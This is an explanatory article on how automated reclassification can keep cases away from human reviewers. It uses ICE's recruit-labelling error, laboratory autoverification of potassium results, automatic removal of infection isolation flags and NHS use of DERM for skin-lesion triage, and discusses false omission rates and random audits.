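# Human Review of Automated Reclassifications: How Algorithmic Decisions Bypass Reviewers

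## How a changed label can take a case away from its reviewer

In automated reclassification, software changes the status, category or flag on a record. It might mark a laboratory result "cleared", a mole "benign", an insurance claim "fraud" or a voter "noncitizen". Hospitals, insurers and public agencies use these labels to sort cases, and the label often determines whether a person reviews a case at all. Some of the software uses machine learning, which derives its criteria from past examples, but much of it applies a fixed rule written by a programmer or matches records between two databases. Any of these methods can produce a wrong label that also keeps the case away from the person who might have noticed the mistake.

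In the autumn of 2025, for example, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that arrests and deports immigrants, was trying to add 10,000 officers in a few months. It used what officials called an AI tool to identify applicants who had already worked in law enforcement. Two unnamed officials told NBC News in January 2026 that the tool had put every applicant with the word "officer" in their résumé into that group, and The Independent's *AI error pushed new ICE agents into the field without proper training* gives the same account. A "compliance officer" qualified, according to The Daily Beast's *ICE Barbie’s Recruitment Blitz Hit by Embarrassing Tech Error*, as did people who had only written that they hoped to become an ICE officer.

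A recruit's label determined how much training they got. Newcomers to policing had to take an eight-week course in person at a federal academy in Georgia, with instruction in immigration law and firearms. Experienced officers took a four-week course online. In December 2026, a federal inspector general found that recruits could work through the online course at their own pace and retake the exams without limit, and that some had finished in under two hours, according to CBS News' *ICE weakened training requirements for new recruits as it ramped up hiring*.

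Neither The Independent nor The Daily Beast names anyone who compared the label with the résumé before the label took effect. The officials described staff reading résumés by hand and then calling recruits back to Georgia only after ICE had found the error, more than a month into the recruitment drive.

The two sides disagree about the scale. The officials could not say how many recruits had too little training, or how many of them had already gone out to make arrests. They added that field offices train new officers further and had probably done so here. The Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent department, told The Daily Beast that the "snag" had affected 200 of 12,000 hires, that all 200 had reported for the full course, and that nobody had gone on enforcement duty without proper training. The officials also said that the tool had labelled most new applicants as police. The department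 expected experienced officers to make up more than 85 percent of its new hires, so most of those labels could have been correct.

It is unclear whether the tool was AI in any strong sense. The AI Incident Database's entry for the case, *Incident 1343*, lists the technology and its developers as unknown, and a simple keyword rule can sort on a single word.

### From a wrong label to a missing reviewer

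A flag is a marker on a record that triggers or stops an action, such as isolating a hospital patient, opening an investigation or holding back a payment. If the action is human review, the record joins a review queue, the list of cases waiting for a person to examine them. A routing rule decides which cases enter the queue and which skip it, and can be as short as "send every claim marked suspicious to the fraud team". An auto-cleared case is one that software closes, releases or downgrades without a person examining it.

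With these pieces in place, a single error can go a long way:

1. An organisation decides that a person must examine every record with a certain label, and sets up a routing rule to that effect.
2. It lets software write or change the label, usually to spare the reviewers the obvious cases.
3. The software gets one wrong, and marks as harmless a record that a person would have called suspicious.
4. The routing rule treats the wrong label as it would a right one, and the record stays out of the queue.
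5. The reviewer, who would have seen the mistake on opening the record, never opens it. In the database it now looks the same as all the records that the software cleared correctly.

Only the label is wrong here. The routing rule works as intended, and the reviewer may be excellent. If the software had misspelled the patient's name instead, the reviewer would probably have come across the error during normal work, because no routing rule depends on the spelling of a name.

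When the software's label decides which cases reach a reviewer, the reviewer cannot catch what the software misses, though people often think of the two as checks on the same case. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 records each contain a real problem, and that the software misses 5 percent of such problems and a reviewer misses 10 percent. If both examined every record and their mistakes were independent, only 5 problems would get past both. But if the reviewer sees only the records the software passes on, the software's 50 misses never reach the reviewer, who then misses 95 of the remaining 950, for a total of 145. A reviewer working alone through all 1,000 would have missed 100, so the arrangement saves a great deal of labour but is a weaker safeguard than the reviewer alone.

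*The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) treats failures like this as a separate class because they weaken the human and institutional mechanisms that would have caught the error. The article is a perspective piece with no new measurements, so it is better evidence that the pattern is plausible than that it is common.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) insists on separating prediction, recommendation, decision and execution. "This applicant has probably been a police officer" is a prediction, and enrolling the applicant in the online course is an execution. If a routing rule connects the two directly, nobody makes a decision in between. The paper also separates access control, which governs the data a system may reach, from action control, which governs what it may do. If a review queue depends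 on a database field, permission to edit that field is also permission to close cases, even though it sounds like a matter of access.

One label can affect how several rules apply. ICE recruits with a police background also faced less scrutiny in their background checks, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). A recruit wrongly labeled an "experienced officer" could therefore have missed the weeks of teaching and also had a less thorough background check, though it is not known whether this happened to any of the misclassified recruits.

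Harsh labels can take a case away from its reviewer just as lenient ones can. If a "fraud" label stops a payment automatically, nobody has to open the file. But someone whose money stops arriving will usually notice and may well complain, while a recruit whom the software has excused from eight weeks in Georgia has little reason to complain.

### Four forms of bypass

A bypass is any arrangement in which a decision takes effect without a person having examined the case. It can come about in four ways:

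- No reviewer exists: the organisation has given nobody the job of examining these decisions.
- The case never reaches the reviewer: somebody has the job, but the case does not arrive in front of them.
- The reviewer approves without reading: a person's name is on the decision, but the person did not examine the case.
- The change takes effect before review: somebody does examine the case, after the label has already done its work.

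Approval without reading is often a form of nominal review, in which the reviewer lacks the time, information or authority to change the outcome. Kasneci and Kasneci similarly warn that such review can preserve oversight in name only. Nominal review is a fault in how the organisation has set up the job. It differs from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it against other evidence, which experiments have found even when people were free to disagree. Reviewers with plenty of time can still fall into automation bias, but those with only two seconds for each case have no real chance to avoid it.

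Each form needs a different fix. Hiring more reviewers does not help when the routing rule keeps a case out of their queue. If reviewers already approve cases without reading them, sending them more will not solve the problem. According to the officials, the change at ICE took effect before review, and recruits had already started on the wrong track when the manual check came. It is not publicly known whether anyone was responsible for checking earlier.

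### What the reviewed cases cannot show

Suppose an agency has 100,000 flagged records, and its software auto-clears 80,000 of them and leaves 20,000 for reviewers. The false omission rate is the share of auto-cleared records that the software should not have cleared. If that rate is 0.5 percent, the software has wrongly cleared 400 records that no reviewer has seen.

A manager who wants to know how well the system works will naturally turn to the cases that have a human verdict. Say the reviewers judge all 20,000 correctly, find a real problem in 6,000 and dismiss the other 14,000 as false alarms. The manager now knows that 70 percent of what the software sent on was harmless. That is useful for planning the reviewers' workload, but it has no bearing on the 80,000. The same 6,000 confirmed problems fit very different situations:

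| False omission rate | Wrong clearances among the 80,000 | Real problems confirmed by reviewers | Share of all real problems found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 40 | 6,000 | 99.3% |
| 0.5% | 400 | 6,000 | 93.8% |
| 5% | 4,000 | 6,000 | 60% |

The agency misses four in ten real problems in the bottom row and fewer than one in a hundred in the top row. A report compiled from the reviewers' verdicts would look identical for all three rows.

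The manager also can't apply the reviewers' rate of 30 percent real problems to the cleared records. That would imply 24,000 wrong clearances, which is almost certainly far too many, since the software picked the 20,000 for review because they looked worse. Assuming that the cleared records contain no problems is just as much a guess, and an organisation makes it by default when it counts only the errors it has found. Statisticians who evaluate medical tests call this verification bias. If only patients with a suspicious test result get a definitive examination, the test seems to miss hardly anyone.

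The bias can also reinforce itself, because developers often use reviewers' verdicts to adjust the software or train its next version. Those verdicts include none of the 400 wrong clearances, so the developers have no examples of the error they most need to correct.

To estimate the false omission rate, somebody has to find out whether the software was right about the cases it cleared. Sometimes an error comes to light when a cleared patient falls ill and a doctor traces the illness back to the label, but this is slow and depends on someone making the connection. The more direct method is a random audit, in which people examine a random sample of the cases that skipped review. The sample has to be large enough to detect rare errors. If staff instead choose the cleared records that look odd to them, the agency will learn little about the rest.

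The department's figure of 200 at ICE is presumably based on the manual résumé checks, in which people opened records that the tool had already sorted.

### Why organisations skip review

Letting software clear cases can still be reasonable. In the example just given, 6,400 of the 100,000 flagged records contain a real problem, so an agency that cleared records at random would be wrong 6.4 percent of the time, while the software is wrong in 0.5 percent of its clearances. At five minutes a record, reading the 80,000 cleared records would take about 6,700 hours, or roughly four people working full time for a year. If they caught all 400 wrong clearances, they would have spent nearly 17 hours on each. That is worthwhile if a wrong clearance means an untreated cancer, but not if it means a ten-dollar overpayment. Kasneci and Kasneci, who are wary of automation, would still let software carry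 out low-risk actions alone, with explicit human confirmation for medium-risk actions and independent verification for high-risk ones.

The AI Incident Database lists GRADE, a doctoral admissions algorithm at the University of Texas at Austin, among the cases similar to ICE's. GRADE reportedly reduced the review given to lower-scored applicants.

Delay also harms everyone in the queue, including the large majority with nothing wrong in their files. Organisations under this kind of pressure skip checks with or without software. Foley (2026) reports in *ICE whistleblower warned of 'unprecedented lowering of standards' during hiring spree* that a supervisor of background checks at ICE complained in August 2025 that the human resources division was making final job offers before anyone had completed fingerprinting, identity verification and credit checks. The checks had a backlog, and the agency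 was adding thousands of officers. The complaint did not involve an algorithm. So the fair comparison for an automated system is often a backlog that people are already finding ways around, rather than a careful reader with time for every file.

Fatigue is also a problem, because a reviewer working through the 80,000 would find one wrong clearance in every 200 records, and probably no one could stay attentive for long at that rate. Kasneci and Kasneci use the term "calibration debt" for the way repeated good experiences with a system raise people's reliance on it faster than the evidence warrants, while serious failures are too rare to correct them. Removing the dull cases may help, since nearly one in three of the remaining 20,000 is a real problem, which gives the reviewer a reason to keep looking. But managers can build up calibration debt too. Each month without visible problems makes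 it easier to raise the auto-cleared share from 80 percent to 90, and if nobody audits the cleared cases, no problems will be visible even if the software works badly.

Finally, flags tend to stay on records after the reasons for them have gone. A test result, a complaint or a missed payment triggers the flag, but often nothing triggers its removal, so it stays until somebody remembers to take it off. A patient can be put in isolation because of an infection that cleared up years ago, or a claimant can be treated with suspicion over a dispute that was settled long ago. Staff who see out-of-date flags every day also learn to click past them, and will miss some that are still valid. Software that removes expired flags helps these patients and claimants, as long as it can tell which flags have expired.

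## Laboratory results and infection flags cleared by rule

Hospital laboratories deliberately skip human review of some test results, whereas it is unclear whether ICE ever meant a person to check its recruits' labels. The laboratories call this practice autoverification, and some have used it for more than twenty years. An analyser measures a blood sample and sends the raw result to middleware, a program that connects the analyser to the laboratory's record system. The middleware compares the result with rules that the laboratory's staff have written. If the result breaks no rule, it goes straight into the patient's record, where the doctor who ordered the test can read it. Otherwise, it goes into a queue for a technologist or a specialist in laboratory medicine to review.

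Large laboratories handle so many specimens that it would be hard to clear results without rules. In a talk reported by Titus (2022), Darci Block, co-director of Mayo Clinic's central laboratory, estimated that the laboratory tests about 8,000 specimens a day and delivers roughly one result per second around the clock. Block said that checking results by hand at that pace was so tedious that it tired the staff and made mistakes more likely.

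### One potassium result, check by check

Potassium is a good example because a wrong value can be dangerous and careless sample handling can easily cause one. *The effect of auto-verification on turnaround time* (Çinpolat, 2026) describes the rules for releasing results automatically at a 535-bed university hospital in Çanakkale, Turkey. The rules are fixed and involve no machine learning. Suppose a patient's potassium level was 4.2 millimoles per litre (mmol/L) last month and today's sample reads 4.6, both within the normal range of roughly 3.5 to 5. The software applies all the rules at once, and any violation stops the result's release.

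Some of the rules concern the analyser. The laboratory regularly measures control samples with a known potassium content, and if those results are wrong, the software holds patients' results. It also holds any result the analyser sends with an error code, for instance because the sample has clotted.

The sample itself can also interfere with the result. Red blood cells contain far more potassium than the fluid around them, so if they burst during or after the blood draw (haemolysis), the reading comes out too high. Staff used to check for haemolysis by looking for a red tint, but labels often cover part or all of the tube, as AHRQ PSNet's *Hemolysis Holdup* points out. Modern analysers estimate haemolysis optically and report a haemolysis index. If the index exceeds the limit for potassium, the result goes to a person. In this case, Mayo's middleware holds only the potassium result, releases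 the other results from the same sample and requests a new blood draw.

The number also has to be plausible. A reading above the analyser's measuring range is unreliable, so the laboratory has to dilute the sample and measure it again. If a value is critical, meaning so high or low that the patient may need urgent treatment, the laboratory alerts the doctor and a specialist then verifies the result. The Çanakkale rules for potassium are stricter than either of these checks. The software holds any result outside the reference interval, the range expected in healthy people, so a specialist sees every abnormal potassium result, including those that aren't critical.

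Today's 4.6 passes so far. The last hurdle is the delta check, which compares it with any result from the previous 90 days. Çinpolat calculates the largest change to let through, the reference change value (RCV), with a standard formula:

RCV = 1.96 × √2 × √(CVa² + CVw²)

Here CVa is the percentage scatter of the measurement, and CVw is the ordinary variation in one person's level over time. The formula includes √2 because both the old and new results are subject to these variations, and 1.96 sets the limit so that a stable patient would exceed it by chance about one time in twenty. For potassium, the RCV is 14.4 percent. The patient's rise from 4.2 to 4.6 is 9.5 percent, so the software releases the result. It would have sent a reading of 4.9 to a specialist, even though 4.9 is normal, because the rise would have been almost 17 percent.

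A delta check can show that a tube contains the wrong patient's blood, a mistake that researchers have also used to test human reviewers. Potassium is poorly suited to detecting this mistake because another person's level will often look like the patient's own. Levels typically vary by 3.9 percent within one person and by only 5.3 percent between people, according to the *National recommendations of the Working Group for Post-analytics* by Rimac, Vlašić Tanasković and colleagues (2025), a Croatian guideline. Creatinine, a marker of kidney function, is a better choice because it varies much more between people than within one person.

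Çinpolat's laboratory also compares related tests. Some blood tubes contain EDTA, an additive that prevents clotting and is usually a potassium salt. If a little of it gets into the wrong tube, measured potassium rises and measured calcium falls. The software therefore raises an alert when potassium is above 7 mmol/L and calcium, magnesium or the enzyme ALP is unusually low. It would hold a potassium result that high anyway, but the alert shows the specialist the probable cause.

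These checks do not catch every false reading. Potassium also leaks out of blood cells when a tube stands too long before the laboratory separates the cells from the fluid. Cleveland Clinic's middleware holds potassium results above 6.0 mmol/L if more than four hours have passed since the blood draw. In *Autoverification-based algorithms to detect preanalytical errors*, Wei, Légaré and McShane (2022) found that 30 percent of all outpatient results above 6.0 came from samples with delayed separation. They note that the rule does not stop falsely high values below the cut-off. A patient with dangerously low potassium could therefore get a reading in the normal range, which the software would be unlikely to hold.

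### How many results skip review

The highest published rates of automatic release come from the University of Iowa. Krasowski, Davis and colleagues (2014), in *Autoverification in a core clinical chemistry laboratory at an academic medical center*, reported that the share of results released automatically grew from 40 percent to 99.5 percent over 13 years. For the panel of common blood tests that includes potassium, it was 99.6 percent. More recent papers mostly report lower rates. Gao, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Designing and Evaluating an Autoverification RCV-Based System for Thyroid Function Profiles*, give 75.2 percent for a Beijing hospital, rising to 77.8 percent after they relaxed some limits. The rate at Çanakkale was 71 percent.

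These percentages measure different things. The 71 percent at Çanakkale is a share of individual results. Only 21 percent of tubes there had no result sent to a specialist, because doctors often order many tests on one tube. Each reference interval leaves out 5 percent of healthy people, so a healthy person who takes 20 tests has a 64 percent chance of at least one result outside its interval. Gao and colleagues count whole specimens, but theirs involved at most five thyroid tests, each of which passed between 83 and 91 percent of the time.

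Iowa's rate also reflects a different view of the reviewer's role. Iowa released a high percentage of critical values automatically, whereas Rimac and colleagues recommend that a person validate every critical value and report it to the doctor immediately. Both positions make some sense. If the analyser has measured a dangerous potassium level correctly, a technologist's review will not improve the result, and the patient mainly needs someone to phone the ward. But an extreme value is more likely than a normal one to come from a spoiled sample, and the treatment it triggers is riskier.

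A high release rate saves time. At Çanakkale, the median wait fell from 47 to 41 minutes for emergency results and from 80 to 68 minutes for routine ones. But a high release rate is not evidence of accuracy, since a laboratory could reach 100 percent by deleting all its rules.

### How laboratories test the rules

The usual guidance on autoverification comes from the Clinical and Laboratory Standards Institute (CLSI), a non-profit organisation that develops its documents by member consensus. Its guideline AUTO10, from 2006, covers general design and validation, and AUTO15, from 2019, covers specific laboratory disciplines. Under both, each laboratory sets limits that suit its own patients. Laboratories accredited under the international standard ISO 15189:2022 must also validate their processes, including autoverification, and assess the risks to patients.

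Rimac and colleagues describe a validation in two phases. In the first, staff enter simulated values just below, at and just above each limit, along with absurd values and error messages, and record whether the software would have released them. No real result may go out during this phase. In the second, staff compare the software's decisions on real samples with those made by people, and look closely at any result that the software would have released and a person would not. The guideline also calls for a way to stop automatic release at any time, and for a check at least once a year at first, and after any change to the rules or instruments.

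At Çanakkale, the comparison on real samples found a problem with electrolytes, the group of tests that includes potassium. Çinpolat had set their release limits somewhat wider than the reference interval. Small disturbances, such as unstable voltage or a change in the laboratory's water, could shift a result slightly without triggering the delta check, and the software kept approving these results. Staff discovered this only because they were still reviewing everything by hand. The laboratory then narrowed the limits to the reference interval. Çinpolat did not compare human and software decisions on every sample so, as Çinpolat acknowledges, the rate of wrong releases is unknown.

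Miler, Nikolac Gabaj and Šimić, in *Verification of automated review, release and reporting of results*, measured how often the rules disagreed with specialists, and they propose a step-by-step procedure for other laboratories. They applied the rules one after another to 246,579 past results from 167 tests and had seven specialists in laboratory medicine judge the outcome. The rules would have released 198,879 results, or 80.7 percent. The specialists would have held 45 of those, a false omission rate of about 0.02 percent, or one wrong release in 4,400. The rules also held 2,057 results that the specialists would have released, mostly because of the delta check or a rule based on the median of patients' values.

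The team then assessed the risk to patients with Failure Modes and Effects Analysis, an engineering method that involves listing the ways a process can fail and usually scoring each for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection. Multiplying the scores gives a risk priority number, and Miler and colleagues arrived at zero for all 45 wrong releases. I would not read this as proof that no patient could be harmed, because the product is zero if any one score is zero. The team also could not check what had happened to the patients, because the data were anonymous and contained no clinical details. Two of the seven specialists had also helped to write the rules. The study is good evidence that the rules agree with expert judgment, but weaker evidence about harm.

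In a smaller check by Gao and colleagues during a five-day trial, two senior technologists reviewed a random sample of 151 of the 4,540 thyroid results that the software had passed. They found no mistakes, but with a sample that small, the true error rate could still be as high as 2 percent. Miler and colleagues call a wrong release a "false positive", while Gao and colleagues call it a "false negative", which can confuse readers who compare the studies.

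### What machine learning changes

With fixed rules, any one check can stop a result. A machine-learning model instead combines many measurements into a single score, and the laboratory chooses the score above which a person must review the result. The model can flag an unusual combination of values that are each unremarkable, or let through a result that is slightly unusual in only one respect. But the reviewer no longer sees which rule stopped the result.

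Srirujee and Chokchaipermpoonphol (2026), in *Optimizing Laboratory Autoverification in Complete Blood Count Testing Using Machine Learning*, compared the two approaches on blood counts from a hospital in southern Thailand. They trained several models on four-fifths of 63,201 results from 2024 and tested them on the remaining 12,641. The best was XGBoost, a method that builds a series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. The counts below are worked back from the published percentages:

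| System | Results released | Wrong releases | False omission rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hospital's existing rules | about 4,400 | about 430 | 9.8% |
| XGBoost, looser setting | about 7,300 | about 190 | 2.7% |
| XGBoost, stricter setting | about 6,100 | about 100 | 1.6% |

Even at the stricter setting, the model released more results than the rules did and made under a quarter as many mistakes. The error rates are much higher than Miler's 0.02 percent, but the two studies define a mistake differently. In the Thai study, most results that needed review needed it because the analyser's count of white blood cell types differed from a manual count by more than a set tolerance. Far fewer, 358 in the full dataset, contained blasts, immature cells that can be a sign of leukaemia. The error rate counts a missed blast and a slightly inaccurate cell count equally. The study was also retrospective,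 came from one hospital and left out delta checks.

The wider evidence has similar limits. *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment* (Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad, 2026) reviews research on AI in clinical chemistry published between 2023 and August 2026, and finds that many applications rest mainly on retrospective studies or on validation within one institution. One exception is a verification system that its developers tested in operation. It passed 88 percent of reports and cut the median wait from 89 to 68 minutes. Its reported false-negative rate was 0.62 percent, though the review does not specify which kind of error that covers. Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad want future studies to report wrongly released and needlessly held results separately.

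They also describe a problem with retraining a model that is already in use. The model has already influenced the staff's classifications, and these go into the new training data, so the next version can seem accurate partly because its output matches the previous version's. Fixed rules do not have this problem, since they stay the same until someone rewrites them.

### Isolation flags that expire

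Hospitals also let software clear flags for infections. Methicillin-resistant *Staphylococcus aureus* (MRSA) and vancomycin-resistant enterococci (VRE) are bacteria that resist important antibiotics, and people can carry them without being ill. When a test finds either, the hospital flags the patient's record. The flag triggers contact precautions, which means staff wear gowns and gloves and the patient often gets a single room.

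Most carriers lose the bacteria over time, but doctors and nurses on the wards at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, rarely considered whether a patient could come out of isolation, according to *Timesavers* (Paras, Craig and colleagues, 2024). This left infection preventionists, the staff who run infection control, to check each patient's recent antibiotics and laboratory results, order any missing tests and contact the medical team. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas had the same difficulty, and numerous patients there stayed in isolation indefinitely, according to *Automated Discontinuation of Isolation Precautions* (Cantu, Spallone and colleagues, 2024).

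Mass General Brigham automated two parts of the process in 2023. In time-based removal, the software removes the flag once the patient meets the time criteria in the hospital's policy, with no preventionist involved. Between February and November, it did this for an average of 247 MRSA patients and 100 VRE patients a month. For patients whose release depends on a test, the software orders the test. From June to November, it ordered an average of 200 MRSA tests and 145 VRE cultures a month. Only time-based removal clearly bypasses reviewers, because a test order gathers new evidence and does not by itself remove the flag.

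To estimate the time saved, four preventionists timed themselves reviewing 25 patients and averaged 4.7 minutes per patient. Paras and colleagues multiplied this by the number of automatic removals and test orders to get about 380 hours. The estimate assumes that a preventionist would otherwise have reviewed all of these patients. If many would have stayed flagged, as the account of the old system suggests, the hospital saved less labour than that, and the main benefit went to patients who got out of isolation sooner.

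MD Anderson's programme covers different infections, starting with short-term ones that need no repeat test. It gave each of these flags an expiry date. The team added other infections after a further review. For respiratory viruses and the gut bacterium *C. difficile*, ordering a test puts a "suspected" flag on the record, and a negative result removes it. Cantu and colleagues do not name MRSA or VRE among the infections covered, so their results provide little evidence about how safe it is to remove those flags automatically.

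The programme reduced manual work. Staff removed 58 percent fewer flags by hand in the first year and 88 percent fewer by the end of the 2023 financial year, against a target reduction of 25 percent a year. Over the whole period from 2019, the hospital added 123,115 infections to patients' records and resolved 128,422. The number resolved exceeds the total of the additions and the starting figure of about 2,700 active cases, so the starting figure presumably left out some old flags or counted them differently.

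Neither team reports how many flags the software removed wrongly, or whether infections increased afterwards. Older research gives a rough idea of how reliable a negative test is. *Patient Isolation Precautions*, a review, describes a 2002 study of 116 VRE carriers in which 64 percent became negative. Of those, 92 percent were still negative at the next swab, which implies that about one in twelve tested positive again soon after a single negative result. The review also cites a study of 365 long-stay patients in which only 11 percent of MRSA carriers and 18 percent of VRE carriers became negative, so the reliability of time-based removal depends heavily on the length of the waiting period.

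The harm from a wrongly removed flag depends on whether isolation works, which is also in dispute. *Contact precautions for MRSA and VRE* (Martin, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) notes that data on its effectiveness are limited and that studies have linked it to patient harm. For instance, staff may spend less time with isolated patients. Stanford's hospital stopped routine isolation for VRE in October 2021, according to *Impact of stopping contact precautions on vanA plasmid transmission, Northern California, 2021–2023*. At a hospital with that policy, wrongly removing a VRE flag would not change whether the patient is isolated.

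### Why hospitals accept these bypasses

One argument for autoverification is that anyone on the staff can read the rules. If the 14.4 percent limit for potassium holds back too many results from stable patients, a specialist can see that and argue for another figure. Reviewers' judgment is harder to examine. *Designing and validating an autoverification system of biochemical test results* (Ünlü Gül, Özcan and colleagues, 2022) compared its rules with seven human reviewers, and Çinpolat describes the agreement as minimal to moderate. This makes human review look like a less certain standard, though it does not show whether the rules or the reviewers were right.

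Explicit rules can still fail without warning. After Mayo Clinic installed new instruments, a technologist noticed that the software had not held a result from a haemolysed sample. The new instrument sent a different haemolysis message from the old one, and nobody had added it to the middleware. For three tests, the rule was therefore checking for a message that the instrument never sent. The rule was easy to read, but reading it would not have revealed the problem.

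Validation should have caught this fault. The College of American Pathologists requires the laboratories it accredits to validate autoverification at the start and again after any change that could affect its logic. But the upgrade coincided with staff turnover and the COVID-19 pandemic, and Block said the laboratory had run too few real samples through the whole system. Simulated cases would probably have missed the fault, because their writer has to know which message the instrument sends. For the isolation programmes, neither team describes a trial in which people checked the software's removals before they took effect.

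The exceptions are also much narrower in the laboratory. Software at Çanakkale releases a potassium result only if the machine, the sample, the value and the patient's history all look normal, and any other result goes to a specialist. MD Anderson was similarly cautious and started with infections that need no further test. Removing an MRSA flag after a set time is a bigger step, because the wait makes it more likely that the patient is clear but doesn't confirm it.

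A doctor who receives a released laboratory result may know that it does not fit the patient, but this is not a reliable safeguard. *Evidence-Based Validation of Hemolysis Index Thresholds by Use of Retrospective Clinical Data* (Mays, Greene and Merrill) examined 46 patients for whom doctors had ordered treatment for high potassium after a haemolysed sample. Of these, 42 received a drug to lower their potassium, most of them without a new blood draw first. When software removes an isolation flag, there may be no comparable point at which anyone has reason to question the change. If the flag is removed too early, the next patient in the room may be harmed. A random audit would mean swabbing a sample of the patients whose flags had expired.

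## Skin and breast images sorted by AI before a doctor looks

Some NHS hospitals in England now discharge patients when software classifies a photographed mole as harmless, without any doctor having looked at the picture. They use DERM (Deep Ensemble for Recognition of Malignancy), which the company Skin Analytics developed to sort photographs of skin lesions. A potassium result released by laboratory software, by contrast, still goes to the doctor who ordered the test. In Sweden, researchers have tested a more cautious arrangement for breast screening, in which AI decides whether one or two radiologists read a mammogram, so a human always reads it. Both systems use machine learning and save specialists a lot of time, but the evidence for the Swedish one is much stronger.

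### From photograph to discharge

Of the people GPs refer urgently for suspected skin cancer, 6 percent are confirmed to have it, according to the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on treatments and devices. Dermatologists are scarce. A national review in 2021 counted 659 consultants in the English NHS and 159 full-time vacancies. In 2023/24, about 120,000 of the 650,000 people on the urgent pathway waited longer than the standard 28 days for an answer, according to NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology*.

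At a hospital that uses DERM, a nurse, healthcare assistant or medical photographer first photographs the patient's lesion with a smartphone and a dermoscopic lens, a magnifying attachment for examining skin. Some lesions never go to the software. *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening* (Earnshaw, Cheung and colleagues, 2026) lists the exclusions at a hospital department in North West England, which include lesions on the palms, soles or genitals, lesions under hair or tattoos, lesions wider than 2.3 centimetres, and all patients under 18. Company data cited by NICE suggest that about a quarter of lesions on the urgent pathway are ineligible, and a dermatologist has to assess those without the software.

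Staff upload the remaining photographs. In the version that HealthDay's *EADV* (2026) describes, the software checks that each picture is a dermoscopic image of good enough quality, then assigns a diagnosis. It gives priority to the more dangerous possibilities, so the diagnosis it assigns is not always the most likely one. In an example from Earnshaw and colleagues, the software rates a lesion as 95 percent likely to be a harmless mole and 5 percent likely to be melanoma, the skin cancer that causes the most deaths, but may still label it "melanoma". Each hospital can adjust how cautious the software is.

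If the label is cancer or pre-cancer, a dermatologist reviews the case. If it is "benign", the hospital can discharge the patient from the urgent pathway and send the result with advice to keep watching the lesion and seek help if it changes. NHS England describes the algorithm as fixed, so it does not keep learning from the patients it sorts. However, doctors cannot read it as they could read the laboratory rules at Çanakkale.

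A "benign" result from DERM also gives the patient less information than a dermatologist's opinion would. DERM recognises only six types of benign lesion and two of pre-cancer. Someone whose GP has mistaken an inflammatory skin condition for cancer would normally get a diagnosis and treatment advice at the urgent appointment, but with DERM may move to the non-urgent queue instead. NICE's clinical experts therefore doubted whether the software would free as much of dermatologists' time as the number of discharges suggests.

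### How many cancers the software misses

Sensitivity is the share of cancers that a test flags, and specificity is the share of harmless lesions that it clears. NICE's committee considered three published studies of DERM, one by Thomas and colleagues and two by Marsden and colleagues. The hospital study by Earnshaw and colleagues came later.

| Study | Sensitivity, DERM | Sensitivity, dermatologists | Specificity, DERM | Specificity, dermatologists |
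|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas, 2023 | 96–100% | not compared | 70.1–73.4% | not compared |
| Marsden, 2023 | 96.0% | 93.8% (face to face) | 45.0% | 77.4% |
| Marsden, 2024 | 94.0% | 97.0% (from photographs) | 73.3% | 71.9% |
| Earnshaw, 2026 | 95.3% | 88.5% (face to face) | 21% | 61% |

The sensitivities are similar, at around 95 percent. The committee found no evidence that DERM misses more cancers than dermatologists do, but this doesn't establish that DERM is as sensitive, because neither of the Marsden studies tested for equivalence. The 95 percent confidence interval for DERM in the 2024 study ran from 84.7 to 98.1 percent, so the software could have been missing almost one cancer in six. In the 2023 study, a single dermatologist's opinion was treated as the correct diagnosis for every lesion that hadn't been biopsied.

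The figures from Earnshaw and colleagues cover only the 353 lesions that were biopsied. Doctors do not usually biopsy a lesion that looks harmless, so nearly all the easy cases are missing, and this verification bias makes the specificity of 21 percent much too pessimistic. The comparison is also unfair to the dermatologists. In their 88.5 percent, a cancer counts as missed if they put another diagnosis first on the form, even though they were suspicious enough to send it for biopsy, which was the right test.

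Skin Analytics prefers to measure how often DERM is right when it rules out skin cancer. In an October 2026 press release, the company put this at 99.5 percent, a false omission rate of 0.5 percent (Skin Analytics, 2026). *Evaluating Pathways for AI Dermatology in Skin Cancer Detection*, a report on autonomous use in the NHS, likewise compares DERM and dermatologists on how often they are right when they exclude melanoma. The 99.5 percent figure is plausible, but it depends heavily on how rare cancer is among the people referred.

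If 60 of 1,000 referrals are cancer, software with a sensitivity of 95 percent misses 3 of them. With a specificity of 45 to 73 percent, it also clears 423 to 686 harmless lesions. The false omission rate, the share of cleared lesions that are cancer, is then 0.4 to 0.7 percent, even though the software has missed one cancer in twenty. Because so few referrals are cancer, discharging all 1,000 people without looking at them would be right 94 percent of the time.

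NHS England expects DERM to discharge around 30 percent of cases, which would be 195,000 people a year if every hospital used it. If 0.5 percent of them had cancer, that would be about 1,000 people. Dermatologists would also miss some of these cancers, so the relevant figure is how many more DERM would miss than they would. The academics who assessed the evidence for NICE estimated that having a dermatologist check DERM's discharges would raise sensitivity from 95 percent to around 98 percent. If so, the check would catch more than half of the cancers DERM missed.

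### What a second read finds

In what the NHS calls a second read, a dermatologist looks at the photographs that DERM has labelled benign and can overturn the discharge. *Evaluation of Deep Ensemble for the Recognition of Malignancy (DERM)*, from NIHR ARC KSS, a publicly funded research partnership in south-east England, summarises an evaluation at four sites that the Department of Health and Social Care commissioned. Second readers overturned 754 discharges, or 36 percent. Hospital dermatologists then looked at those patients and discharged 307. Seven of the 754 had cancer, in most cases a low-risk basal cell carcinoma, which grows slowly and seldom spreads.

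These figures imply that the second readers examined about 2,100 planned discharges and found one cancer in every 300. For each cancer found, that is ten hours of a specialist's time even at two minutes per patient, and more than 100 people without cancer went on to further assessment. The evaluation calls the second read "risk averse". At the two trusts that Thomas and colleagues studied, second readers overturned an even larger share of planned discharges, between 40 and 50 percent. An overturned discharge is therefore poor evidence that the software was wrong, and a hospital that counts overturns as errors will greatly overestimate DERM's error rate.

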